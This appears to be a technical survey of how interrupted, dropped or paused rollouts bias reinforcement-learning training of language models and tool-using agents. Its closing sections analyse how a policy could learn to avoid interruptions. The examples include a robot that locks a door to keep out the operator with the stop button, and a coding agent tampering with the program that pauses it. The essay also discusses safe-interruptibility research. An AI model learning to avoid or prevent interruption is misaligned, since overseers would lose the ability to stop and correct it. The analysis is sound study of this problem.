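How an interrupted answer affects training depends on how the system treats it and on what caused the stop. Some stops depend on the system's timing, such as how many weight updates arrive while the policy is generating the answer, so the same text might be stopped in one run but not in another. Others depend on the text, such as when an answer starts repeating itself, and would happen on any hardware.

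### Short answers are more likely to finish

The training jobs in *DeepSeek-V4* share a cluster whose scheduler can take away their processors at any time. The developers say that regenerating unfinished answers from the beginning would be "mathematically incorrect" because it introduces a length bias. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting makes the model more prone to produce short ones. The developers argue for this effect but don't measure it.

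An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that half of the answers to a prompt take a short route of 2,000 tokens and are correct 60% of the time. The other half take a long route of 20,000 tokens and are correct 80% of the time. Every 1,000 tokens carry a 3% chance of interruption, whether or not the answer is on course to be correct. The chances of finishing without an interruption are

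$$0.97^{2}\approx0.941\ \text{(short)},\qquad 0.97^{20}\approx0.544\ \text{(long)}$$

If the system drops every interrupted answer, the share of long answers in the batch falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.544}{0.5\times0.544+0.5\times0.941}\approx0.37$$

Restarting until an answer finishes also gives 37%. Each attempt is a new sample, so restarting an interrupted long answer has an even chance of producing a short one, and the system keeps only attempts that finish.

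Dropping interrupted answers leaves prompts that need long answers underrepresented, but restarting them does not. Suppose a hard problem always takes 20,000 tokens and an easy one always takes 2,000. Dropping removes 46% of the answers to the hard problem and 6% of those to the easy one. Restarting eventually gives both problems their full number of answers, so it distorts lengths only among answers to the same prompt.

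The bias is smaller if the system lets second attempts finish, as RollPacker does in its rounds without early stopping. In the illustration, long answers would then make up 40% of the batch. Those that finish at the first attempt account for 27%, and half of the 26% that start again account for the other 13%.

DeepSeek's developers mention that restarting each answer with the same random seed would also remove the bias. If the generation software is deterministic and the weights haven't changed, the second attempt reproduces the first attempt token by token, so a long answer can't turn into a short one. The drawback is that the same tokens must be generated again, which DeepSeek's token log avoids. In the illustration, completing one long answer by restarting would take about $(0.97^{-20}-1)/0.03\approx28$ blocks of 1,000 tokens on average, instead of 20.

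### From a shorter batch to a shorter policy

A batch with fewer long answers doesn't necessarily teach the policy to write shorter ones. To see why, let a single number $\phi$ control the policy's choice of route, with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ for the long route. At $\phi=0$ the two routes are equally likely. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\phi$ is then +0.5 for a long answer and −0.5 for a short one. Averaged over a large batch, the policy gradient is

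$$G=0.5\,\big[s_L(r_L-b)-s_S(r_S-b)\big]$$

where $s_L$ and $s_S$ are the shares of long and short answers in the batch, $r_L$ and $r_S$ their average rewards, and $b$ the baseline. A positive $G$ makes the long route more likely.

If the system resumes every answer and the weights don't change, both shares are 0.5 and the baseline cancels:

$$G=0.5\,(0.5\times0.8-0.5\times0.6)=+0.050$$

Training favours the long route, as it should, because that route is more accurate.

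If the system drops interrupted answers, the average rewards of the remaining ones are still 0.8 and 0.6, but the shares are 0.366 and 0.634. Without a baseline,

$$G=0.5\,(0.366\times0.8-0.634\times0.6)\approx-0.044$$

so training favours the less accurate route. Every correct answer makes its own route more likely, and the short route has more correct answers in the batch simply because more of its answers survive.

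With the average reward of the surviving answers as the baseline, $b$ is 0.673 and

$$G=0.5\,(0.366\times0.127+0.634\times0.073)\approx+0.046$$

The baseline stops the short route from gaining just because it has more answers. Long answers score above the average and short ones below it, so training moves towards the long route almost as strongly as before. The baseline doesn't have to be exact, since in this example any value above about 0.33 moves training in the right direction.

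If the system instead keeps the interrupted answers and scores them as zero, the shares stay at 0.5 but the average rewards fall to $0.544\times0.8\approx0.435$ for long answers and $0.941\times0.6\approx0.565$ for short ones. Then

$$G=0.5\,(0.5\times0.435-0.5\times0.565)\approx-0.032$$

The baseline cancels again, so it can't correct the direction.

| Treatment of interrupted answers | Long share | Average reward, long | Average reward, short | Gradient without a baseline | Gradient with batch-mean baseline |
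|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Drop | 37% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.044 | +0.046 |
| Restart until one finishes | 37% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.044 | +0.046 |
| Score as zero | 50% | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.032 | −0.032 |

Dropping and restarting cause *selection bias*: they change the mixture of answers in the batch but not the score of any answer in it. Scoring interrupted answers as zero causes lost reward, as defined by $\Delta(h)$. An interrupted long answer loses 0.80 on average and a short one 0.60. Because interruptions affect 46% of long answers but only 6% of short ones, the average loss across all answers is about 0.37 for the long route and 0.04 for the short one. The difference is larger than the long route's 0.20 lead in accuracy. With these lengths and accuracies, scoring interruptions as zero favours the worse route once the chance of interruption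 exceeds about 1.6% per 1,000 tokens.

DeepSeek is therefore right that restarting interrupted answers skews the batch towards short ones. Whether the trained policy also favours short answers depends on the baseline, and in the illustration a batch-mean baseline prevents this. The illustration assumes a large batch, but real groups are much smaller. In a group of four answers, restarting raises the chance that all four are short from 6% to 16%, and the policy can't learn anything about the long route from such a group.

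DeepSeek uses the same rollout service for on-policy distillation, in which a model learns to match teacher models' token probabilities on answers it generates itself. The distillation loss has no reward or baseline, but losing long answers would still bias training because the model would get less practice on their later parts.

### Dropping answers that are too old

*Motif 3* describes a system that labels each trajectory with the policy version that generated it and the training step that may use it. The system discards samples more than one optimiser step old, so whether an answer enters training depends on the system's timing. If a step's batch isn't ready, the trainer waits.

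In-flight updates can spread a single answer over several versions, and the developers don't explain which version the label records. If it records the version that started the answer, the limit would mainly exclude long answers. Suppose an update arrived every 10,000 tokens. A 20,000-token answer would span two updates and be too old by the time it finished, while a 2,000-token answer would span at most one. A strict limit would then remove every long answer, rather than the 46% in the earlier illustration, and a baseline can't help when there are no long answers left to compare.

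This is a worst case, because a trainer that waits for its data produces updates more slowly, so long answers have longer to finish. The developers don't report how many answers the limit removes or how long those answers are. *Intern-S2-Preview* allows a lag of three updates, which gives long answers more time but creates the same kind of bias.

As in that system, the discarded answers aren't scored as zero, but the correct ones lose their credit.

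### Stopping stragglers and masking their tokens

The longest answer in a step can also be stopped before it finishes. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers as the survey of rollout efficiency discussed earlier, describes a scheduler that does this on top of AReaL. The scheduler first tries to speed up slow answers by moving requests from busy processors to idle ones, which changes neither the text nor the weights. Once every remaining answer has its own generating engine, moving requests no longer helps, and the scheduler may stop the longest answer.

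It does so only under these conditions:

- The number of running answers has fallen below half of the step's peak.
- The answer is among the 5% with the most work left, and it has at least 1.5 times as much left as the first answer outside this group.
- At least three other answers to the same prompt have finished. The default group has four.
- The policy has written at least 128 tokens of the answer.
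- The number of stops in this step is below 5% of the peak number of running answers.

Most of these conditions depend on the system's timing. Whether an answer's text is kept depends on how many other answers are still running and whether the rest of its group has finished. The cap limits how much the stops can change the training data.

The system keeps the partial answer but masks it, so its tokens get no gradient. One passage describes the mask as starting "past the last token", which would leave everything the policy wrote in the loss. But the abstract, the evaluation and the overhead measurements all treat the partial output as masked, so that passage is probably a mistake.

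Masking the tokens prevents them from being penalised, but stopping the answer can still affect the rest of the group. If three answers have finished and all are wrong, while a fourth is on course to be correct, stopping the fourth leaves three equal scores. The policy then learns nothing from the group, even though three finished answers are enough to calculate an average. Gholipour and colleagues suggest that future versions could also consider how much the finished answers' rewards differ.

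The stopped answer must also stay out of the group's average. If the three finished answers are all correct, they have zero advantage on their own. Including the stopped answer with a score of zero would give each finished answer an advantage of about +0.58, so training would reinforce the shorter answers even though the long one was masked. The paper's explanation of the three-answer rule implies that the average uses only finished answers, but the paper doesn't state this outright.

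The clearest test of stopping used a 14-billion-parameter model on AMC12, a set of competition mathematics problems, with groups of eight answers and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Each run lasted 40 steps and used one random seed.

| Cap on stops per step | Change in rollout time | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
| No stops | – | 0.779 |
| 2% | −18.9% | 0.830 |
| 5% | −25.0% | 0.823 |
| 10% | +9.3% | 0.758 |

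These figures suggest that a small number of stops did no harm, but they don't show that stopping improves learning. The rewards are averages over the last 40 steps, which seems to mean the whole run, so they don't measure the final policy. The paper doesn't specify whether the averages include the stopped answers. If they don't, stopping answers that are failing would raise the average even if the policy learned nothing extra.

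The 10% cap lowered the reward and made rollouts slower. Gholipour and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but they suggest too many stops may remove long answers that still carry a useful training signal.

In a longer, 300-step comparison, the average reward over the last 40 steps was 0.763 with TAILROLL and 0.761 without it. The TAILROLL run combined stopping with moving requests between processors, and the researchers didn't measure how often the stopping rule fired. In their tests on recorded workloads, it fired between 0.02 and 0.15 times per step. If it was equally rare in the 300-step run, the similar rewards are weak evidence about the rule's effect.

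### Ending answers that seem to be failing

Early-stopping proximal policy optimization, the method in *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), stops an answer because of what the policy has written and deliberately scores it as a failure. A wrong step early in an answer can make the rest a waste of computation, so the method tries to detect such failures during generation.

For each token, it measures how far the sampled choice was from the policy's favourite:

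$$g_t=\max_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the policy samples its most likely token, $g_t$ is zero. If the favourite had a probability of 0.6 and the policy sampled a token with a probability of 0.1, $g_t$ is $\log 6\approx1.79$. The system rescales these values using averages from earlier batches and smooths them over the answer to get a running score $z_t$. It stops the answer when

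$$z_t>\beta\,\max\big(V(s_t),\varepsilon\big)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value model's estimate of the future reward, $\varepsilon$ a small minimum, and $\beta$ a multiplier. An answer with an estimated value of 0.8 can therefore deviate four times as far as one with a value of 0.2. The rule stays off at the start of training, until the value model has become reliable.

This rule doesn't depend on how busy the processors are, but it does depend on the policy, the value model and the batch averages. These all change during training, so the system might stop a text at one step and let the same text continue at another. The system can also adjust $\beta$ to keep the share of stopped answers near a target. When too few answers trigger the rule, it lowers $\beta$ within a set range, which makes the rule stricter. The method could then keep stopping answers even as the policy makes fewer mistakes.

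When the rule fires, the last token gets a failure reward $r_{\text{fail}}$, and the system counts no reward after it. The change in expected reward at that token is

$$\delta_t=r_{\text{fail}}-V(s_t)$$

With a failure reward of 0 and an estimated value of 0.20, the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ at the stop is −0.20. This negative signal spreads back to earlier tokens and is strongest near the stop. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, by contrast, sets $\delta_t$ to zero at its stopping points.

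Li and colleagues cite work on time limits by Pardo and colleagues to support their approach, but Pardo and colleagues recommended estimating the future reward after a stop that the environment didn't cause. The training system causes ESPO's stop, so treating it as a failure is justified only if the answer would have failed.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can end answers that look uncertain at one point but would have recovered. The Kimi Team wanted its policy to learn from such recoveries. If a stopped answer had a 20% chance of success, stopping it loses 0.20 in expected reward, plus any further penalty if $r_{\text{fail}}$ is negative.

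An experiment with random stops shows how much the choice of answers matters. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO without early stopping | 45.25% |
| ESPO | 46.28% |
| Random stops at the same rate as ESPO | 42.4% |

Random stopping produced answers of similar average length to ESPO's, but accuracy was almost three points lower than without stopping. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a system scores arbitrary interruptions as failures. Interruptions that depend on machine load are much more like random stops than like ESPO's targeted ones, because they are unrelated to whether the answer is going wrong.

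The differences are small, however. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, although Li and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each. ESPO's lead was larger on AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, where it scored 85.83% and PPO scored 82.94%. ESPO also generated 22% fewer tokens than PPO over 500 training steps. Part of this reduction comes directly from cutting answers off, so it isn't enough to show that the policy learned to reason more briefly.

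Li and colleagues argue that a single failure reward is safer than penalising every unlikely token, which could push the policy to become more predictable instead of solving the task. Their method may still create some of this pressure, because an answer made of likely tokens is less likely to trigger a stop. Rescaling by the batch average weakens the pressure, because a policy that became more predictable everywhere would also lower the average that the system compares each answer against.

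### Penalties for repetition and length

Unlike the token-budget pause, the repetition check in *Kimi k1.5* depends on what the answer says. The system stops repetitive answers early to save computation, and can also penalise them to discourage redundant text.

Stopping an answer and penalising it have separate effects on the reward. Suppose an answer is stuck in a loop and has only a 2% chance of recovering. Ending it with a score of zero lowers the expected reward by 0.02, and a penalty of 0.5 would lower it by another 0.5. Nearly all of the loss then comes from the penalty, which is a deliberate judgement about the text. Stopping has a larger effect if the detector misclassifies useful repetition as a loop, as it might in a proof that treats several similar cases in almost the same words. If that proof had a 70% chance of success, ending it would lower the expected reward by 0.70 even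 without a penalty.

A length penalty can lower the reward of an uninterrupted answer. In their PipelineRL experiments, Piché and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and subtract a soft penalty when the answer comes close to the maximum length. If such a penalty began at 14,000 tokens and grew linearly to 0.5 at 16,000, a correct answer would score 1 at 14,000 tokens, 0.75 at 15,000 and 0.5 at 16,000. The policy would learn to finish earlier, before it reached a hard cut-off.

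Like the length reward in Kimi k1.5, such a length penalty counts only tokens, so weight updates during an answer don't change it. If answers get shorter during training with this reward, the penalty could explain the change even if the updates had no effect.

Motif 3 leaves overlong answers out of the loss when training most of its teacher models, which specialise in particular kinds of task. The maximum length ranges from 8,000 to 192,000 tokens, depending on the task. This avoids penalising reasoning that might have led to a correct result, but it also means that no answer above the maximum can earn credit. The rule again selects answers by length, but here the limit doesn't depend on the system's timing.

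The teacher for long documents has a different rule because it can earn reward for declining to answer. A judge gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for one that makes no attempt, and 0 for an incorrect one. Incomplete answers score 0 without reaching the judge, so the teacher can't leave an answer unfinished to earn the 0.333 meant for admitting that it doesn't know. However, an answer that was about to reach a correct conclusion when it hit the limit also scores 0.

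## Pausing an agent that uses tools and environments

Much of a coding agent's progress exists outside the text it generates. The agent edits files, installs packages and starts programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that runs its commands. *Miles v0.1* describes a setup in which each task gets a fresh sandbox and a test suite checks at the end whether the agent has solved the task. The score therefore depends on the state of the sandbox, regardless of what the agent has written about it.

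Suppose the system pauses an agent that has just fixed a bug in a file. If the system saves only the tokens and later resumes the agent in a fresh sandbox, those tokens still describe the fix, but the file contains the bug again. The agent has no reason to repeat the edit, so the tests fail.

A text-only answer can continue correctly from its prefix $h$. An agent also needs its environment state $e$, which includes files, running processes, databases, browser sessions and clocks. Let $V(h,e)$ be the expected reward from that point. If the environment changes from $e$ to $e'$ during a pause and the weights stay the same, the lost reward is

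$$\Delta(h,e)=V(h,e)-V(h,e')$$

This is zero if the environment hasn't changed or the changes don't matter to the task. It can also be negative, for example if a slow build finishes during the pause and the agent no longer has to wait for it.

### AgentMath limits both tokens and tool calls

*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applied partial rollouts to a model that solves competition mathematics problems using Python code. When the model finishes a block of code, generation stops while a sandbox runs it. The output, including any error message or timeout notice, then goes into the text, and the model continues. Trajectories on hard problems averaged 24,000 tokens and about 27 tool calls.

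A token budget alone wouldn't stop an agent that writes little but makes many slow calls, so AgentMath divides each trajectory into segments with limits on both. A segment ends when:

- the policy finishes its answer;
- the segment reaches its token limit;
- the segment reaches its limit on tool calls; or
- the whole trajectory reaches a global limit on tokens or tool calls.

If the answer is finished or has reached a global limit, the trajectory goes to the trainer. Otherwise it goes into a pool of unfinished tasks. In each iteration, the scheduler draws tasks from this pool and from the new problems, and generates one segment for each.

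In the last stage of training, a segment could have up to 24,000 tokens and 24 tool calls, and a trajectory up to 96,000 tokens and 96 calls. An agent that makes 60 evenly spaced calls over 40,000 tokens would pause after 24 calls, at 16,000 tokens, and again after 48 calls, at 32,000 tokens. With the token limit alone, it would pause once, at 24,000 tokens.

A trajectory that reaches either global limit is stopped permanently and gets no reward unless it already contains a correct answer. Luo and colleagues started with global limits of 48,000 tokens and 48 calls, and raised them when more than 10% of trajectories reached them.

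The published algorithm does not make clear whether every paused task eventually resumes. After each iteration, it replaces the whole pool of stored tasks with those left unfinished in that iteration, so a stored task that the scheduler hadn't drawn would disappear. This may be a simplification in the write-up. If the software works this way, pausing a task could prevent its trajectory from ever reaching the trainer.

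Luo and colleagues report that dividing trajectories into segments made training 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast. Their detailed measurements give a slightly wider range. In one comparison, the time per training step fell from 2,100–2,500 seconds to 1,100–1,300, a speedup of about 1.9 at the midpoints. Another varied the maximum number of segments per trajectory:

| Segments | Hours for 100 steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
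|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 70.5% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 28 | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| 4 | 22 | 70.8% | 60.7% |
| 6 | 22 | 69.8% | 60.1% |
| 8 | 23 | 69.5% | 60.5% |

Two segments made training 2.2 times as fast, four made it 2.8 times as fast, and more than four brought no further gain. Because resumed tasks have long prefixes that need more prefill, the system counts them as heavier when it distributes work among the generating engines. This reduced the step time further, to 750–900 seconds.

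Pausing had little or no effect on accuracy, but an agent solving mathematics problems with short Python programs is easy to resume. Luo and colleagues treat code execution as deterministic. They ask for self-contained code blocks in their instructions for creating training examples, and an error message in one example shows the code running as a temporary script. Each call therefore probably starts from scratch and leaves nothing in the sandbox to save, and they don't describe saving any sandbox state. Their results are good evidence that an agent's text can be resumed, but weak evidence about resuming an agent with a running server or an open browser.

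The reward in AgentMath also does not depend on elapsed time. A correct answer earns 1 point plus a bonus of 0.1 and another 0.01 per tool call, with the bonus capped at 1. Waiting in the pool does not change the answer or the number of calls.

### Restoring the exact tokens

Even the tokens the policy has written can change during a pause if the system saves them as plain text, because several token sequences can spell the same word. If the policy wrote "test_server" as three tokens, "test", "_ser" and "ver", the system might convert the saved text back into two, "test" and "_server".

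The text looks the same, but the policy now continues from a different token prefix, which can change its next-token probabilities. In training, "_server" has no recorded probability to use in its importance ratio, because the generator recorded probabilities for three tokens and the trainer receives only two.

An agent's earlier output can be altered at every turn, even without a pause. *Miles v0.1* explains that the model's output passes through software that extracts tool calls and through a *chat template*, which arranges messages in the format the model expects. These steps can split words into different tokens, remove earlier reasoning or slightly change the form of a tool call.

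The remedy is to keep a *token-in, token-out* record. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) defines the aim as ensuring that the trainer evaluates exactly the tokens that the generating software consumed and produced. In Miles, a session server stores the original token IDs. When a tool returns a result, the server tokenizes only the new message and appends the result to the stored sequence. The trainer masks the tokens that the model didn't write. Resuming from this record restores the prefix exactly.

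The guide *Agentic RL* gives one rule: never convert generated tokens to text and back. The rule works if the chat template is *prefix-preserving* for tool messages, which means that adding a tool result leaves everything before it unchanged. A template that deletes old reasoning whenever a new result arrives is not prefix-preserving. According to the guide, most templates already are. The alternative is to write and maintain separate formatting software for each family of models.

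Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can start subagents and shorten their own context during a task, so one task can produce several trajectories and need a more complicated record. The Miles developers are working on a training method for such tools that records the full tree of trajectories.

With an exact token record, the model reads the same history after a pause, but the files and programs it refers to may no longer exist.

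### Environment delays and the length of pauses

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for agents and reports how long its environments take when training an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks. When everything worked, a training step averaged 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and setting up the environments 15%. In steps where environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and setup took 78% of the rollout time.

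Setup means downloading a software image and starting a container from it. When hundreds of containers start at once, they compete for the network, processors and disks, and the slowest can take hundreds of seconds to set up. In a production run on more than 3,000 processors, long setup failures occurred in 7 of 60 iterations. Caching the images closer to the machines then raised the setup success rate above 99.99%.

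Slow environments can also make a trajectory stale. By default, RollArt aborts a trajectory if it started more than one model version ago. If updates arrive every six minutes, a ten-minute test run spans at least one update and often two, so the trajectory could become too old while the agent waits for its tests. This follows from the rule, but Gao and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

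Pauses for in-flight weight updates are usually much shorter, so few logins would expire during one. In one run with Miles, they lasted 3 to 5 seconds. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, a faster transfer method cut the weight update from 53.3 seconds to 7.2. RollArt does most of its transfer in the background, leaving a delay of 1.4 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 9.6 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter one.

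Partial rollouts can wait much longer. In AgentMath, a task that reaches its segment limit early must wait for the other segments to finish and the weights to be updated. With steps of 750 to 900 seconds, the wait could exceed ten minutes. A five-minute pause is therefore realistic for a system that stops agents between training iterations.

### Pausing only the model

The next three cases use the same invented task. An agent has 30 minutes to repair the account page of a web application. After 18 minutes, it has written a correct fix, started a test server that logs users out after four minutes without a request, and logged in to check the page. The system then pauses the agent for five minutes.

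The simplest design stops the model and leaves the environment running. RollArt's update procedure blocks new generation requests, loads the weights, rebuilds the KV cache and resumes generation. A separate manager runs each environment, and the update procedure does not stop the programs or clocks inside it. In *INTELLECT-3*, the interruption also applies to the generating servers. Gao and colleagues report slow and failed environments, but they do not report a login expiring during an update or a reward being lost as a result. The outcome for the agent in this example is therefore inferred from the design.

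When the agent resumes, the last result in its context is a successful login. It requests the account page and gets the login page instead. If the 30-minute limit keeps running during the pause, the agent has 7 minutes left rather than 12.

The agent can lose reward by misreading the result. Suppose it would have succeeded 80% of the time without the pause. After the pause, it recognises the expired login in 90% of cases, logs in again and still succeeds 80% of the time. In the other 10%, it concludes that its fix has broken the login and rewrites correct code, which lowers its chance of success to 20%. Ignoring the deadline, the expected reward is

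$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

so the pause costs 0.06. The deadline can cost more. If the agent needs another eight minutes of work, it would have finished in the original 12 but can't finish in 7, even if it logs in again at once.

### Pausing between turns

A system can instead let the current command finish, record its output, and pause before prompting the model for its next action. AgentMath's tool-call limit appears to stop a segment there, while its token limit can stop the model in the middle of a sentence or a line of code.

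Pausing between turns ensures that the saved text includes the result of every completed command. No command is waiting for input from the model, and none can time out halfway through. But background programs and the login timer keep running. In the example, the agent's context ends with a successful login, but that login expires during the pause, so the agent's next request returns the login page again.

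The remaining time depends on the *harness*, the program that passes commands and results between the model and the sandbox. The agent still has 12 minutes if the harness counts only time during turns, but 7 if it set a fixed deadline at the start of the task. With the first method, the pause can't make the agent miss its deadline, although the expired login can still lower the expected reward from 0.80 to 0.74.

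The harness could keep a paused agent logged in to a website by sending a request every few minutes, but it would have to know which sessions the agent needs. RollArt uses persistent sessions and repeated connection attempts to reduce timeouts, but these protect the connection between the training system and the environment. They wouldn't keep a website login active inside the sandbox.

### Saving and restoring both

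The most complete method saves a *snapshot* of the sandbox along with the token record. The snapshot has to include memory and running processes as well as files, because the files alone wouldn't restore the running test server. It also has to match the token record in time. If the system saved the sandbox before the agent fixed the page but saved the tokens afterwards, the agent would resume with a record of a fix that was missing from the sandbox. Saving both between turns makes this mismatch easier to avoid.

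When the system restores the snapshot, the test server runs again with the login still in memory. It may reject the login, depending on how it measures time. If it uses a timer that stopped with the sandbox, the timer resumes where it left off, so the login is still valid and the agent sees the account page. If it stored an expiry time of 14:04 and the restored sandbox's clock shows the actual time of 14:05, the login has expired.

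The system could also restore the old clock. The agent would then have 12 minutes left and would read the same page as without the pause. If the weights are also unchanged and the task uses nothing outside the sandbox, the expected reward stays at 0.80. The pause is then a hidden interruption, as it is for a fully restored text-only answer.

A snapshot can't stop systems outside the agent's environment. If the agent had logged in to a website on another company's servers, the site's login timer would keep running during the pause, and the agent would get the login page after all. The site's data could also have changed. A harness that counted real time would still leave the agent only 7 minutes.

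Rebuilding the sandbox by rerunning the agent's earlier commands would avoid storing the sandbox's memory. This works only if the commands produce the same results each time, and a command that installs the latest version of a package might install a different version the second time. Each rebuild also repeats the setup, which RollArt's measurements show can be slow and sometimes fails.

### What an agent can observe of a pause

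The model processes no tokens during a pause, so it has no direct sign that time is passing. An agent with tools can still find evidence of the elapsed time in later results, such as a jump between two log timestamps, an expired login, a test run that finished sooner than expected, or a message that the agent has 7 minutes left.

These signs show that time has passed but not why, since a slow network or an overloaded machine can cause the same delay. Gao and colleagues found that both setup and individual commands sometimes take far longer than usual. A five-second weight update would therefore be hard to distinguish from an ordinary slow command, but a ten-minute wait between training iterations would stand out more, especially if the agent had recently checked the time.

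The trainer usually masks tool results in the loss, so the policy doesn't learn to write timestamps or error messages. But the results stay in its context and affect what it does next. Training reinforces or discourages those later actions, including how the agent responds to an expired login or a shorter deadline.

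## Whether a policy could learn to avoid interruptions

An agent that finds its login has expired after a pause may learn to log in again, which is good recovery. It could also learn to work in ways that make pauses rarer or less harmful. Such learned avoidance would require more than an occasional loss of reward to develop.

### What learned avoidance requires

Suppose a policy can handle a task in two ways, A and B, and chooses A with probability $q$. Without interruptions, they earn average rewards of $r_A$ and $r_B$. The system interrupts them with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and each interruption costs $c_A$ or $c_B$ on average, where the cost is the lost reward $\Delta(h)$. If a single number controls the choice, as in the earlier illustration with long and short routes, the expected policy gradient towards A is

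$$G=q(1-q)\big[(r_A-r_B)+(p_Bc_B-p_Ac_A)\big]$$

The first difference in the brackets reflects how well each way does the task. The second is the effect of interruption, which favours whichever way loses less. It affects learning only under these conditions:

- Interruption changes the training signal. For a fully restored pause, $c_A$ and $c_B$ are zero and the second difference disappears.
- The policy's behaviour affects the chance or the cost of an interruption. If both ways lose equally, the two terms cancel.
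- Training samples the behaviour that reduces the loss. If the policy never tries A, $q$ is zero and so is the gradient.

The formula leaves out selection, which can change the training signal without lowering any score. This happens, for example, when a system drops interrupted answers. An interruption can also raise the score, if newer weights finish the answer better than the old ones would have. Training then slightly favors behavior that makes interruptions more likely.

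Policies vary the length of their answers, so training constantly samples shorter ones. A coding agent would much more rarely tamper with the program that pauses it, if the sandbox allowed it at all. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour that occurs in half of rollouts, but about 0.0001 for one that occurs in one rollout in 10,000. The same difference in reward therefore pushes the policy about 2,500 times less strongly for the rarer behaviour, although the push grows as that behaviour becomes more common.

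A policy could learn to avoid interruptions without representing them. In the earlier illustration, scoring interrupted answers as zero made training favour the short route, even though the policy's input would contain no mention of interruptions. Phrases that tend to begin a long answer, such as a proposal to check the result by another method, would have lower average rewards, so training would make them less likely.

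*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) makes the same point about robots with a stop button. A robot that has never detected the button may lock a door by chance and keep the operator out. The trial then lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot learns to lock the door.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) asks how people could repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to prevent or seek the stops. In the paper's example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers consider carrying boxes more important.

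Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, instead of an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $h$ its history, it actually follows

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_tI(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_tI(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here $I(h)$ is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy the agent must follow during one, such as standing still. The factor $\theta_t$ limits how often interruptions take effect. It stays below 1 early on so that the agent can explore, and rises towards 1 over time.

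An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it learns a policy that would eventually be as good as the best possible one if the interruptions stopped. This guarantee concerns only the limit of endless training, so the agent could still avoid interruptions during training.

### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, they adjust the estimate towards different targets:

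$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent will take the best next action, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption may force on it.

In a small example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can take a cautious action that earns 0.9 and keeps it in the same state, or a bold action that earns 1 and moves it to another state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. A reward loses half its value with each step of delay, so earning 1 at every step is worth 2.

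Suppose both algorithms start with the correct values for a world without interruptions, in which the forced action is worth $0+0.5\times2=1$. Interruptions then start to occur on half of the visits to the other state. For the bold action, Q-learning's target is $1+0.5\times2=2$ whether or not an interruption follows. Sarsa's target is 2 without an interruption and $1+0.5\times1=1.5$ with one, for an average of 1.75. The target for the cautious action is $0.9+0.5\times2=1.9$ in both algorithms. Q-learning therefore still ranks the bold action higher, while Sarsa begins to rank the cautious action higher, which earns a tenth less reward per step but avoids interruptions.

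Sarsa's choice is better if the interruptions continue, because always being cautious is worth 1.8 and the bold policy is worth at most 1.75. To be safely interruptible, the agent therefore has to give up some of the reward it could actually get. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified algorithm computes its target using a next action sampled from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forces a different one.

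### Interruptions that affect other learners

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui et al., 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, although nobody ever interrupts it.

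With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn rather than by the best policy. The agents must keep exploring every action in every state, and the probability of any particular update, given the agents' current value estimates, the state and the action, must not depend on how often interruptions take effect.

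Q-learning meets these requirements if each agent can see what all the others do and explores enough. It can fail if an agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 when their choices match. Interruptions force the second agent to choose 1, which it already prefers, so it chooses 0 only when it explores and isn't interrupted. If it explores 20% of the time and picks at random when it does, choosing 0 earns the first agent a reward 10% of the time without interruptions and 5% of the time if interruptions take effect half the time. Because the first agent sees only its own actions, it can't tell why choosing 0 has become less valuable.

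El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent when an interruption has occurred and discarding the interrupted steps from training. This works because, in their model, an interruption doesn't depend on the step's outcome, given the state and actions. If interruptions happened only on moves into one state, discarding those steps would make that state seem unreachable.

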